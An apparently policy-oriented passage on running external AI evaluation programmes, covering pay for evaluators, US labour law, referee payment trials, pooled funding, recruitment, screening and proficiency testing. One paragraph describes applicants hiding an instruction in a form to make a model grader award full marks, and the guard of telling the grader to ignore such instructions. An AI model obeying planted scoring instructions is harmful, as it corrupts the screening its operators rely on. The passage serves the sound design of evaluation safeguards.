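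Pay alone wouldn't widen the pool, though. Felisi and colleagues also report that reviewers from emerging regions accept and complete more of the reviews offered to them, yet did only 18.9% of the reviews on one large platform between 2013 and 2017. Nearly all editors were based elsewhere, and they tended to invite people from their own regions. A programme can likewise limit the range of its evaluators by inviting too narrow a group.

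People also seem less willing to work unpaid when the beneficiary is wealthy. Seghier, who edits a journal that struggles to find referees, writes in *Paying reviewers and regulating the number of papers* (2025) that one reason for the shortage is that academics increasingly resent working for publishers that make very large profits and contribute little to research. He would like reviewing to become a paid profession, which he thinks might attract retired researchers and people who enjoy evaluating papers but won't do it for free. Some evaluators presumably also resent unpaid work for AI companies, which are worth far more than any academic publisher.

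### What US labour law allows

A company in the United States also faces a legal limit on unpaid work, even if its volunteers are happy to do it. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets the federal minimum wage, currently $7.25 an hour. The Department of Labor, which enforces the Act, holds that employees may not volunteer for a for-profit private employer. People can volunteer for charities and public bodies.

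Someone who is called a volunteer can still be an employee under the US Fair Labor Standards Act. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the Supreme Court held that members of a religious foundation who staffed its commercial businesses, including service stations, were employees even though they insisted they were volunteers. The Court treated the food, clothing and shelter they received as wages in another form. It reasoned that if people could waive the Act's protection by testifying that they worked voluntarily, employers could pressure them into doing so.

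The Act doesn't cover everyone who does something useful for a company. In *Walling v. Portland Terminal* (1947), the Court decided that trainee railway brakemen on a short unpaid course were not employees. It said Congress had not meant to include people who work on someone else's activities purely for their own purposes or pleasure, with no promise or expectation of pay. By that reasoning, a chemist who tests a public chatbot at home out of curiosity is probably not an employee. The Act also excludes genuine independent contractors, but courts judge that status by how the work is done rather than by what the contract calls it, and California applies a stricter test than federal law.

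America Online may be the nearest precedent in the technology industry. In the 1990s, thousands of volunteers helped run its chat rooms and message boards in return for free or cheap accounts. Some sued for wages in 1999, saying their work included scheduled shifts and written reports, and the company eventually settled for a reported $15 million. An unpaid programme that looks too much like employment can therefore be expensive for a company, although a settlement doesn't establish what the law is.

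An AI company's legal risk therefore grows as it schedules and supervises its volunteers and uses their results commercially. Free credits may not reduce that risk, given how the Court treated food and shelter. A token payment could even increase it. An evaluator who receives $100 for a 40-hour task earns $2.50 an hour, and the payment suggests that both sides expected her to be compensated. None of these cases concerned AI testing, so a company should take legal advice before it asks anyone in the United States to work for nothing. Salaried employees of organisations like METR don't raise this problem, because their employer pays them.

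### How a small payment can reduce effort

Crowding out happens when a reward makes people less willing to do work they were already doing for other reasons. It is an exception, since economists usually expect people to do more of something if they are paid for it. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) sets out the best-known model of how this can happen among people who care what others think of them.

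Suppose that an evaluator chooses how much work to do, which the model calls *a*. Her net benefit is:

(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + x × [γ_a × E(v_a) − γ_y × E(v_y)]

The terms mean the following:

- **v_a** is the intrinsic value of the work to her. She might enjoy it or care about its results.
- **y** is the payment for each unit of work, and **v_y** is how much she cares about money.
- **C(a)** is the cost to her of doing that much work, mainly in time and effort.
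- **E(v_a)** is what other people conclude about how much she cares about the work itself, once they have seen how much she does and what it pays. **E(v_y)** is what they conclude about her interest in money.
- **γ_a** is how much she wants to look caring, **γ_y** is how much she wants not to look greedy, and **x** is how visible her work is. The observer can also be herself, if she wants to think well of her own motives.

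Other people can see an evaluator's work and any payment she receives, but not her motives. If she is unpaid, they can reasonably attribute a large contribution to how much she cares. If she is paid, she might be doing it for the money, so the same contribution is weaker evidence that she cares.

The model makes it possible to calculate how much. Suppose that the two motives vary independently and follow a bell curve across the population, that they have equal spread once the units are chosen suitably, and that each extra unit of work costs more than the last. An observer then credits this share of any extra work to caring:

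1 ÷ (1 + y²)

The table shows possible results using invented values, in which intrinsic motives alone produce 1 unit of work, money adds half a unit for each unit of payment, and reputation adds up to 2 units. It leaves out any wish not to look greedy.

| Payment | Share credited to caring | Work from intrinsic motives | Work from money | Work from reputation | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
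| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 3.12 |

Here a modest payment reduces the amount of work people do, because it weakens the reputational motive more than the money adds to their motivation. The programme has to pay a good deal before it gets more work than it had for free. With different values, the dip can disappear. If nobody sees the work, for example, reputation adds nothing and every increase in pay brings more work. But people who strongly dislike looking greedy can respond badly to even a tiny payment.

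An audit programme should disclose even small payments, because readers can't judge an evaluator's independence without knowing who paid her. Reimbursing her expenses seems safer than paying her a small fee, because she makes no profit and observers have little reason to suspect that she did the work for money.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported two experiments on small payments in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). In one, 160 Israeli students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some got nothing more, and others got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In the other, 180 high-school pupils went door to door in pairs, collecting for charity. Some pairs got no commission, and others got 1% or 10% of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own funds.

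| Task | No extra pay | Very small pay | Larger pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test, average correct answers of 50 | 28 | 23 (0.1 shekel each) | 35 (1 shekel), 34 (3 shekels) |
| Charity collection, average shekels per pair | 239 | 154 (1%) | 219 (10%) |

The smallest payment produced the worst results in both the charity collection and the IQ test. Reputation might explain the charity result, but it explains the IQ result less convincingly because the test had no obvious audience. The students may have found a tenth of a shekel insulting, or started to treat the questions as badly paid work. Crowding out therefore probably has several causes, and Bénabou and Tirole's model covers only some of them.

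These were young people doing brief, one-off tasks, and an experienced biologist assessing a dangerous model may react differently. The most plausible lesson for AI evaluation is to avoid paying very small amounts for small units of work, such as a dollar for each test prompt. The trials with journal referees are a better guide to the effect of a larger flat fee, such as $200 for a day's review.

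### What happened when journals paid referees

Journal refereeing is the closest parallel to reviewing an AI company's methods, and several journals have experimented with paying for it, though their approaches differed.

In the most careful experiment, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups (*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, 2014). The first group had six weeks to write their report, the second had four weeks, and the third had four weeks plus $100 if they met the deadline. The fourth was told that the journal would publish its referees' turnaround times.

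Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested paying peer reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine* in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*. Between September 2023 and March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between ordinary invitations and ones offering $250. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, the researchers said they knew of no earlier experiment on paying referees at a medical journal.

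*Fast & Fair peer review*, by Daniel Gorelick and Alejandra Clark, describes a pilot in which the journal *Biology Open* changed several things at once. From July to December 2024, for manuscripts handled by two of its ten academic editors, the journal signed contracts with reviewers in advance, paid them per manuscript or through a retainer, and promised authors a decision within seven working days. In 2025 it extended the scheme to most submissions and paid reviewers £220 per manuscript, but only if they delivered a good review on time.

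In the oldest of these studies, Thompson and others compared reports from before and after a journal introduced payments. Huisman and Smits (2017) summarise the results in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*.

| Journal | Comparison | Acceptance and completion | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics* | Random assignment; $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | Little or no effect on acceptance | Shorter deadline cut the median by 12 days; cash cut it by another 8 | Little or no effect |
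| *Critical Care Medicine* | Alternating two-week blocks; $250 or nothing | Accepted: 52.7% paid, 47.8% unpaid. Completed: 49.8% and 42.2% of invitations | About 11 days paid, 12 unpaid | No difference found |
| *Biology Open*, 2024 pilot | Two editors' manuscripts against the usual process | No comparison available | 4.6 working days on average, about ten times faster | Adequate, with similar rejection rates |
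| *Biology Open*, 2025 | Paid scheme against remaining unpaid reviews | Accepted: 67% paid, 23% unpaid. Of those, 98% and 87% completed | First decision in 5.5 working days, against 37.7 | Fewer low-scoring reviews |
| Journal studied by Thompson and others | Before and after payment | No comparison available | Median first response fell from 90 to 70 days | Not compared directly; paid reports were longer |

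The *Biology Open* figures exaggerate what payment alone can do. The 2025 results come from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Most of the people invited to review said yes, but they had already signed up for paid reviewing. The unpaid route also handled unusual manuscripts. According to Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, these were papers for which the journal had no contracted reviewer with the right expertise, and papers transferred from sister journals after a rejection. Contracts and a strict timetable may account for much of the improvement. Someone who runs a programme could copy the whole package without knowing which part worked, but shouldn't expect the same result from just adding a fee to existing invitations.

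Cotton and colleagues' results come closer to isolating the effect of a fee. The difference in acceptance, about five percentage points, could easily be chance. The fee seems to have had more effect on whether people finished. Of the referees who accepted, 94% of those offered cash submitted a review, against 88% of those who weren't. But the extra reviews were expensive. The journal paid $250 each for 206 reviews, a total of $51,500. At the unpaid rate, the same invitations would have produced about 175. The roughly 31 extra reviews therefore cost more than $1,600 each, because the journal also paid everyone who would have done the work for nothing.

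If a programme mainly wants speed, it should first try a shorter deadline. In Chetty and colleagues' experiment, cutting the deadline from six weeks to four saved more time than paying $100 did, and it cost nothing. Payment may still help with the worst delays. In the study by Thompson and others, 16% of first responses took more than six months without payment, compared with only 1% with payment.

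No trial found that payment made reviews worse. At *Critical Care Medicine*, editors scored 205 of the 333 reviews, and the paid and unpaid ones did about equally well. On the scale they used, described by Maslove and Cotton (2025) in *Effect of incentives on peer review completion*, a score of 50 or less means that the reviewer seems not to have read the paper, and 71 to 80 means that the comments helped the editor reach a decision. The comparison leaves out the 128 unscored reviews, and editors could have missed subtler differences. Review quality was also adequate in the *Biology Open* pilot, according to a summary on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints.

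Chetty and colleagues also tested directly for crowding out. If the $100 had reduced referees' goodwill, the paid referees should have become slower once the payments stopped. They were no slower than the referees who had only ever had the four-week deadline.

These trials are reassuring about modest fees for short expert reviews, but they leave open how fees would affect AI evaluators. Referees are mostly anonymous, so hardly anyone sees their work and they have little public reputation for a payment to damage. Bénabou and Tirole's model would therefore predict little crowding out of this kind. A volunteer who publishes her findings about a chatbot under her own name is in a different position, and none of these trials tested payments to people like her. Refereeing is also quick, with Huisman and Smits citing an estimate of a few hours to a day per report. A fee that seems generous for an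 afternoon's work could seem insulting for a three-week audit.

Setting up payments also costs money. The *Biology Open* pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, but only £16,820 of that went to reviewers, as EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) reports. Legal fees for the contracts came to £5,815, and most of the rest went on staff and systems. *Biology Open 2024*, the journal's account of that year, reports 20 manuscripts, which works out at about £840 per manuscript for reviewers and at least £2,500 overall. Some of the spending was a one-off, so later manuscripts should have cost less. But a small AI evaluation programme would face similar one-off costs, so it might do better to hire a few evaluators through an organisation that already has a payroll.

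### Separating who pays from who evaluates

A pooled fund, such as the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, pays evaluators so that they don't depend on the company they assess. Because that company isn't her client, an evaluator doesn't risk losing its business by writing a harsh report.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting with a voluntary fund run by an independent nonprofit. The leading companies would pay in a small share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, which they compare with the audit fees of large listed firms. Spending on AI has risen steeply since then, so the same share would now raise more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and charitable donors could add to the fund.

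Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay, because a voluntary fund lasts only as long as its contributors' goodwill. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is an example of the problem. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. By contrast, US law has required drug companies since 1992 to pay fees towards the government's review of their products.

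Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body decide which evaluators are qualified and that a separately governed administrator assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting assessment plans. The administrator would check that each plan was technically adequate before comparing prices, so that the cheapest evaluator wouldn't automatically win. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick the one most likely to be lenient. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

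Such a fund wouldn't remove the other ties. The company would still control access unless the law or the fund's rules guaranteed it, and evaluators could still hope for jobs there. If the fund relied on a handful of AI companies, the people running it might also become reluctant to offend the industry, even if no single company could punish them. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by giving a public body the power to approve fees. Charitable contributions would help too.

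The proposals mostly concern organisations rather than individuals, although Kalkar and colleagues expect that some evaluators could be one-person consultancies. A small programme could apply the same principle without waiting for legislation if a university or charity collected donations from several companies, chose the reviewers itself and paid each the same fee whatever they found. If only one company contributed, the programme would look independent but would not be, because that company could stop giving.

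### Choosing an arrangement for each task

The length of a task, the secrecy it requires and evaluators' exposure to harmful material help determine whether to pay them. The need for independence determines who should pay.

Any one of the first three can justify proper pay. Trying to elicit violent abuse from a chatbot is unpleasant work done at the organisers' request, even if it takes only two hours. A week under an NDA may be pleasant, but leaves the volunteer with nothing to publish. Proper pay means roughly what the evaluator could earn from comparable professional work, plus her computing costs. A modest flat fee is reasonable for a short review, and the referee trials suggest it does no harm. For longer tasks, a programme that can't afford to pay properly should ask for less work instead of offering a token sum.

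The table applies this to common tasks. Its recommendations are judgements based on the arguments and trials above, and nobody has tested them on AI evaluators. For any unpaid task, a company in the United States should also check its legal position.

| Task | Length | Secrecy | Harmful material | Need for independence | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for everyday errors in a public chatbot | Hours, at times the volunteer chooses | None | Little | Low | Unpaid, with expenses covered |
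| Commenting on a published risk report | An evening to a day | None | Little | High | Unpaid, or a modest flat fee from a charity |
| Trying to elicit abuse or violence at a public event | Hours | None | Heavy | Low to moderate | Proper pay from the company or organiser, with freedom to stop |
| Reviewing a company's unpublished test methods | One to three days | NDA | Little | Moderate to high | Proper fee from a third party, with a right to publish conclusions |
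| Red teaming an unreleased model to help its developer fix it | Days to weeks | NDA | Likely | Low | Proper fee from the company, the same whatever the tester finds |
| An audit on which regulators or the public will rely | Weeks to months | Partial | Varies | High | Salary from a donor-funded organisation or a pooled fund |

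## Recruiting evaluators and checking their expertise

Once a programme knows what it can pay, it has to find evaluators and check whether they are competent. A sensible order is to define the skills the audit needs, choose where to recruit, screen applicants, check their conflicts of interest, train them, and admit them on trial. If the programme starts by asking friends in the field instead, the audit will cover whatever those friends happen to know.

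### Deciding which skills the audit needs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses outside experts. OpenAI begins with what it doesn't yet know about a model and the threats that testers should consider. Ideally, each area of testing has its own guiding question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers determine which fields to recruit from. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias in the model's output.

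OpenAI's staff generally choose the areas first, because they have already seen early test results. Outside experts can then refine or expand the list. This is efficient, but it lets the company decide which risks matter before any outsider is involved. For an audit that the public will rely on, it would be better if someone outside the company drew up the list.

The company also tries to vary its testers' professions, education, gender, age, location and languages. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, but argue that a team also needs people who can interview users, run controlled experiments and explain the findings to readers outside the field. For accessibility tests, they point to a framework that calls for disabled people on the red team and testing in homes and workplaces.

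Suppose an audit tests whether a chatbot would help a novice make a toxic chemical, including when the novice writes in Swahili. The audit needs a chemist who can tell a working procedure from a plausible but useless one. It also needs a fluent Swahili speaker, someone practised at getting round safeguards, and someone who can design a fair comparison between novices with and without the chatbot. Hardly anyone can do all of this, so the programme should advertise separate roles.

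Research on journal refereeing offers some support for recruiting evaluators with skills the audit team lacks. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, in which adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts the most. The trials covered scientific papers, but an AI audit with three chemists and no statistician would probably also gain more from a statistician than from a fourth chemist.

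Ahmad and colleagues note that a reliable automated test, where one exists, may be a better choice than testing by hand, so some areas may need no recruits. They also expected that human testers would need more knowledge as models improve. A chemistry student who could spot a chatbot's mistakes in 2023 may now be unable to tell whether a fluent answer is dangerous, so a programme should review its expertise requirements with each new model.

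### Choosing where to look

Each recruitment channel tends to reach a particular sort of person. An open call can reach strangers, including capable newcomers no organiser would have thought to invite. But it tends to miss people who don't follow AI news and senior specialists who are too busy to fill in a form. A vague call may attract nobody. Some journals and preprint sites invite anyone to comment on a manuscript, yet Aczel and colleagues report that many preprints receive no feedback. A programme that publishes a risk report and invites anyone to comment could also get no response.

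Direct invitations work better for rare expertise, such as knowledge of a particular toxin. But organisers invite people they have heard of, just as the journal editors mostly chose referees from their own regions. Journal software now suggests referees, which might widen the search, although an editor still has to check that the suggestions make sense. An AI audit programme could similarly search for people who have recently published on the topic.

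Referrals are cheap, and the referrer vouches for the candidate's reliability, but they bring in more people like the referrer. For example, few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were women, so a programme that relied on their referrals would have been unlikely to correct that imbalance.

Competitions let a programme see people's skills before it admits them. Unlike an application form, a good score in an online arena shows that someone can break a model, but it doesn't show that they can write a clear report or judge how much a flaw matters. Competitions also miss experts who dislike competing, and probably most chemists and social workers, who may never have heard of such contests.

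Public events reach the most people at once. The DEF CON event in 2023 had more than 2,000 volunteers. A second generative red-teaming event there in 2024 drew 495 people, who tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in a bug bounty. Most audits have only a handful of evaluators, but a visitor who attacks a chatbot for part of an afternoon contributes much less than an evaluator who reviews a model for a week. Both events took place in Las Vegas, which suits people who can afford the trip and feel at home among hackers. In February 2024, organisers inspired by the first event held one in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, and built it around uses of AI in Black life. Local events like this can reach testers whom a conference misses, although the objections to unpaid public events apply to them too.

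| Channel | Reaches | Tends to miss | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Strangers, newcomers, people with time | Busy specialists; people who don't follow AI news | Filling most places in a large programme |
| Direct invitation | Known experts in a narrow field | Anyone the organisers haven't heard of | Rare expertise |
| Referral | People whose reliability someone can vouch for | People outside the referrer's circle | A last few places at short notice |
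| Competition | People with proven skill at attacking models | Domain experts; people who dislike contests | Red teaming |
| Public event | Large numbers, including first-time testers | People who can't travel or wouldn't feel welcome | Finding everyday failures, and spotting talent |

Most programmes would do best with a mixture of recruiting channels, such as an open call with a few places kept for invited specialists. They should ask all applicants how they heard about the work. After two or three rounds, they could see which channel brought in the people who finished the work, which is more useful than knowing which brought in the most applications.

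### Screening 800 applicants with a model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic screened participants for a jailbreak bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude. All but six of the 405 came through a notice on Anthropic's website. The paper shows how to screen a large pool of applicants, but because the programme was paid, it gives little evidence of how many people would have applied without pay.

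On the form, applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic admitted the highest scorers and also considered applicants' availability. Those invited included professors, experienced red-teaming contractors, full-time bug hunters and what Sharma and colleagues call motivated newcomers.

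A model can do part of the screening well. It can read 800 forms in an afternoon, apply the same instructions to each, and judge a newcomer's thoughtful answer by the same standard as a professor's. It can probably identify applicants who wrote one careless line or misused basic terms.

The ethics score is the hardest to trust, because it measures whether an applicant can write an ethical answer, and someone who planned to sell a jailbreak could write one too. Effort is also hard to judge now that any applicant can ask a chatbot for three polished paragraphs. The skill score depends on how well applicants describe their skill, which favours fluent writers of English over experts who say little about their work.

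Jailbreakers are also the applicants most likely to try to manipulate the scorer. An applicant could hide an instruction in the form telling the model to award full marks. Sharma and colleagues guarded against this kind of trick by instructing the model that graded jailbreaks to disregard any instructions to give a high score. The scoring prompt for applications needs the same protection. A programme could treat a successful trick as evidence of skill, though it might also raise doubts about the applicant's ethics.

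The scores of the people invited don't show whether those who scored 5 did better work than those who scored 3. A programme that uses a model for screening can find out by comparing scores with later performance. But if it admits only high scorers, it can't learn how the people it turned away would have performed. Giving a few places, say one in ten, to randomly chosen lower scorers would show whether the cut-off is worth having. For work with dangerous material, these places should go only to people who have passed the other checks.

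A short work sample is a better test of expertise than a personal statement. An applicant could read two pages of a published risk report and identify the weakest claim, or test a public chatbot for 30 minutes and write up one finding. Two people should mark the samples of anyone near the cut-off. The task must be small because rejected applicants will have done it for nothing.

### A small pool, close to the companies

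According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and contractors. Part of the reason must be that the profession is too new to have standard training. Another is that most people who work with unreleased models do so at the companies, so experience of testing these models tends to come through a past job, a contract or a friend at a company.

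The same paper cites a 2026 analysis by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who find "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees. The two groups often move in the same circles and think alike about which AI risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this will produce a monoculture, in which evaluators share too many assumptions to scrutinise each other's work properly. They don't claim to have measured its effects.

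Shared assumptions can undo the main benefit of having several reviewers. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 30% of the flaws in a system. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Now suppose that 20% of the flaws are of a kind that none of them would think to look for, because they all learned the subject in the same place. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, which means that she misses 12.5% of the remaining flaws. The share that all three miss is then:

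0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.20

The group now misses a fifth of the flaws instead of about one in 37, and adding ten more people with the same background would hardly help. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. For example, evaluators who all think weapons are the main danger might write hundreds of chemistry prompts and never check how the chatbot answers a suicidal teenager. Readers of the report may also take the evaluators' agreement as confirmation, even though it partly reflects their similar training.

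Evaluators can be biased without acting in bad faith. Kalkar and colleagues point out that expectations can affect what an expert notices and which evidence she follows up, and that forensic science had to develop safeguards against this even among honest examiners. Former employees often know where the problems are, so excluding everyone with company ties would be a mistake. A better rule is to put at least one person from outside the field on every audit and let her add her own tests.

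Financial conflicts are easier to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues adopt a recusal rule from a 2025 paper by Stosz and colleagues. The rule covers shares in the company held by an evaluator or her family. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluation organisations from selling the companies they evaluate advice on how to fix the problems found. They compare this ban to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

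A rule about equity doesn't cover most volunteers' conflicts, such as the hope of a job at the company. Early access can also give a tester a stake in the work, since Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers with research or business interests may gain an unfair head start on everyone else. A declaration form for volunteers should therefore ask about:

- shares and options, including those left over from an old job
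- past employment, current contracts and any job application in progress
- grants or free model use from the company or a competitor
- close friends or family on the teams whose work she would assess
- any paper or product she hopes to base on what she sees

Evaluators should disclose most of these ties but need to recuse themselves over only some of them. A programme that excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company might have no evaluators left. Political and ideological conflicts are even harder to assess, and Kalkar and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to do so.

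### Testing people on cases with known answers

Attending training is weak evidence that someone can evaluate. Aczel and colleagues found little evidence that training makes journal referees better, and telling referees what a journal expected only slightly affected their reviews. An AI programme still needs training to explain its tools, confidentiality rules and reporting form, but it needs another way to find out who is competent.

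Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories, in which candidates work through cases whose answers the examiners already know. Where possible, some of these cases would be mixed into routine work without being identified, to see whether evaluators are as careful there as in an exam. An accredited outside body would run the tests.

Known answers are important because experts are unreliable judges of each other. A meta-analysis of 45 studies, which Aczel and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of only 0.34 between two referees' ratings of the same manuscript. If a candidate and a senior evaluator disagree about a borderline case, either could be wrong.

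To build such a test, a programme could take a real risk report and plant errors in it, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data or a comparison with the wrong model. It should also count how often a candidate criticises sound passages, because otherwise someone who objects to everything would get full marks.

The test also has to be long enough. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, a mediocre one catches 60%, and the programme can plant either 10 errors or 30.

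| Test | Pass mark | Good reviewers who pass | Mediocre reviewers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 planted errors | 8 | 68% | 17% |
| 30 planted errors | 22 | 87% | 9% |

The short test turns away nearly a third of the good reviewers. A volunteer programme needs them, but it can't reasonably ask applicants to find 30 errors in an evening. One compromise is to use the short test to identify people who need help and to plant a few errors in each of their early assignments, which add up to a longer test over time. A whole fake case would be a poor use of time for a volunteer who does only three reviews a year. Organisers should tell evaluators when they join that some material is planted, and must remove it before anything goes to the company or the public.

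These tests have a limit, however well designed. Kalkar and colleagues note that a person can apply a method perfectly even though the method cannot support the claim people base on it. For example, an evaluator might score every answer exactly as instructed when the questions don't measure whether a novice could build the weapon.

Kalkar and colleagues also want a professional certificate, modelled on one in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Evaluators would renew it periodically, as holders of the association's privacy credential do every two years. It would have specialised versions for different sectors or regions, because someone who can evaluate AI tutors in classrooms may know nothing about cyberattacks. As of November 2026, neither the criteria for this certificate nor the bodies to award it existed. High fees or long courses would exclude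 many volunteers from an already small pool. Until a certificate is available, a programme can keep its own record of the tasks on which each evaluator has proved reliable.

### How ABET admits its volunteers

ABET, an American nonprofit, accredits degree programmes in engineering, computing and science. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a precedent for overseeing AI evaluators without a government agency, and it is also a good model for recruiting unpaid experts. More than 2,200 people volunteer for ABET. Many are programme evaluators, who visit a university and judge whether a degree meets published criteria.

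Professional societies choose the evaluators for their own fields. AIHA, which represents industrial hygienists, invites all its members to apply, and an advisory group selects from the applicants. ABET's *Society Requirements for Program Evaluator Candidates* lists each society's criteria. Civil engineers need at least ten years of experience, while the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) accepts five.

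CSAB, the society for computing, has perhaps the most useful approach for AI programmes. It looks for up-to-date technical knowledge, clear English, teamwork, dependability and an ability to meet deadlines. These qualities come from the list ABET uses to appraise evaluators after each visit. An AI programme could also select people on the criteria it will later judge them by, if it wrote its appraisal form before its application form. CSAB requires applicants to explain why they are qualified to evaluate a particular discipline, and it won't accept a CV in place of a full answer.

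ABET trains candidate evaluators from January to June. According to its *Become a Program Evaluator*, they spend 12 to 20 hours on an online course with three quizzes. At least four weeks later, they attend a workshop, traditionally a day and a half long, where experienced evaluators lead them through a simulated visit. Each candidate has a mentor who answers questions before and after the workshop, according to ABET's *2024 Program Evaluator Candidate Training Modules* (2024). After candidates complete the course, the society decides whether to appoint them.

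The chemical, agricultural and industrial engineering societies also require candidates to observe a real visit before becoming evaluators. The nuclear engineers only encourage it, and some societies don't mention it. IISE's *Be an ABET Program Evaluator*, from the industrial engineers' society, says that the candidate shadows an experienced evaluator and that she or her employer pays for the travel. This would put off candidates whose employers won't pay, so an AI programme should cover the cost or let candidates observe online. The observed review is worth copying. A newcomer to AI evaluation could review the same material as an experienced colleague, write her own findings before seeing his, and then discuss the differences with him.

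After each visit, the university programme and the team chair assess the evaluator, and she assesses the chair and her teammates. She sees her results at the end of the cycle, according to ABET's *Current Program Evaluators*. Every spring she also signs a conflict-of-interest statement and reports any new conflicts. AI audit programmes should be careful about letting companies assess evaluators, since a company that could mark down a harsh evaluator would have some power over her. It would be safer to ask the company only whether she made factual errors and behaved professionally.

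IISE's *becoming a program evaluator* asks ABET volunteers for a five-year appointment with at least one visit a year, and ASEE asks for six years. CMAA's *ABET PEV Volunteer* describes a lighter commitment for construction managers, with training that stays valid for three years and six to nine days of work per visit. ABET requires retraining every five years, or sooner if someone has been inactive for two. Five years is too long for AI evaluation, where the systems may change completely within a year and many of the best recruits will be students. A renewable one-year term seems more realistic, with a short retest for each major change in the models.

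ABET has a closeness problem too. ASEE requires university applicants to be associated with an accredited programme, so most academic evaluators come from departments that have already passed, though ASEE can waive the rule to make the pool more diverse or to recruit abroad. ABET's procedures are thorough, but they don't prove that its evaluators judge well, and they depend on published criteria that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The observed first review and the practice of appointing people only after training would carry over most easily.

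### How many people to invite

IISE and the mechanical engineers' society add only as many new evaluators as they expect to need. This avoids training people who then have nothing to do, but both groups must estimate how many will drop out at each stage.

The best-known figure on invitations comes from journal refereeing. Publons, a service that tracks peer review, found that the number of invitations needed to secure one reviewer rose from 1.9 in 2013 to 2.4 in 2018, as Aczel and colleagues report. Suppose that an AI programme needs 12 completed reviews and that 75% of the people who agree will finish. The 75% is only an illustration, and each programme should replace it with its own figure. The calculation runs backwards from the reviews:

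12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 reviewers

16 × 2.4 = 38.4, or about 39 invitations

If each reviewer has a 75% chance of finishing, independently of the others, 16 reviewers will produce 12 reviews on average, but fewer than 12 about 37% of the time. A programme that must have 12 reviews therefore needs more than 16 reviewers. With 19, which would take about 46 invitations, the risk of falling short drops to about 8%.

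The Publons figure of 2.4 invitations per reviewer is also uncertain. If "secure" means that the reviewer delivered a report, the figure already allows for dropouts, and the programme needs only 29 invitations. Unpaid referees at *Critical Care Medicine* completed 42.2% of the reviews they were invited to do, which gives the same number. But the Publons figure is from 2018. If the number of invitations per reviewer had kept rising at the same rate, it would now be about 3.2, and 16 reviewers would take 52 invitations.

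In an open call, by contrast, people apply before the programme selects them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of their 405 invited red teamers became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the safeguards at least three times. That is 45% of those invited and 23% of those who applied, even with up to $15,000 on offer for a successful jailbreak. At the same rates, a programme would need about 53 applications to get 12 active testers. A volunteer programme should therefore keep a waiting list and send its invitations in two batches, so that it can adjust the second after seeing the response to the first.

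## Setting the workload and matching reviewers to tasks

Most volunteers have a few spare hours a week, while an audit of an AI company can take hundreds of hours and often has to finish before a launch. Someone has to divide the audit into tasks small enough for volunteers' schedules, assign each task to a person who knows the subject, and combine the results. Planning should start with the company's timetable because it limits what is possible.

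### How little time evaluators get

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving them days, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of near-final models.

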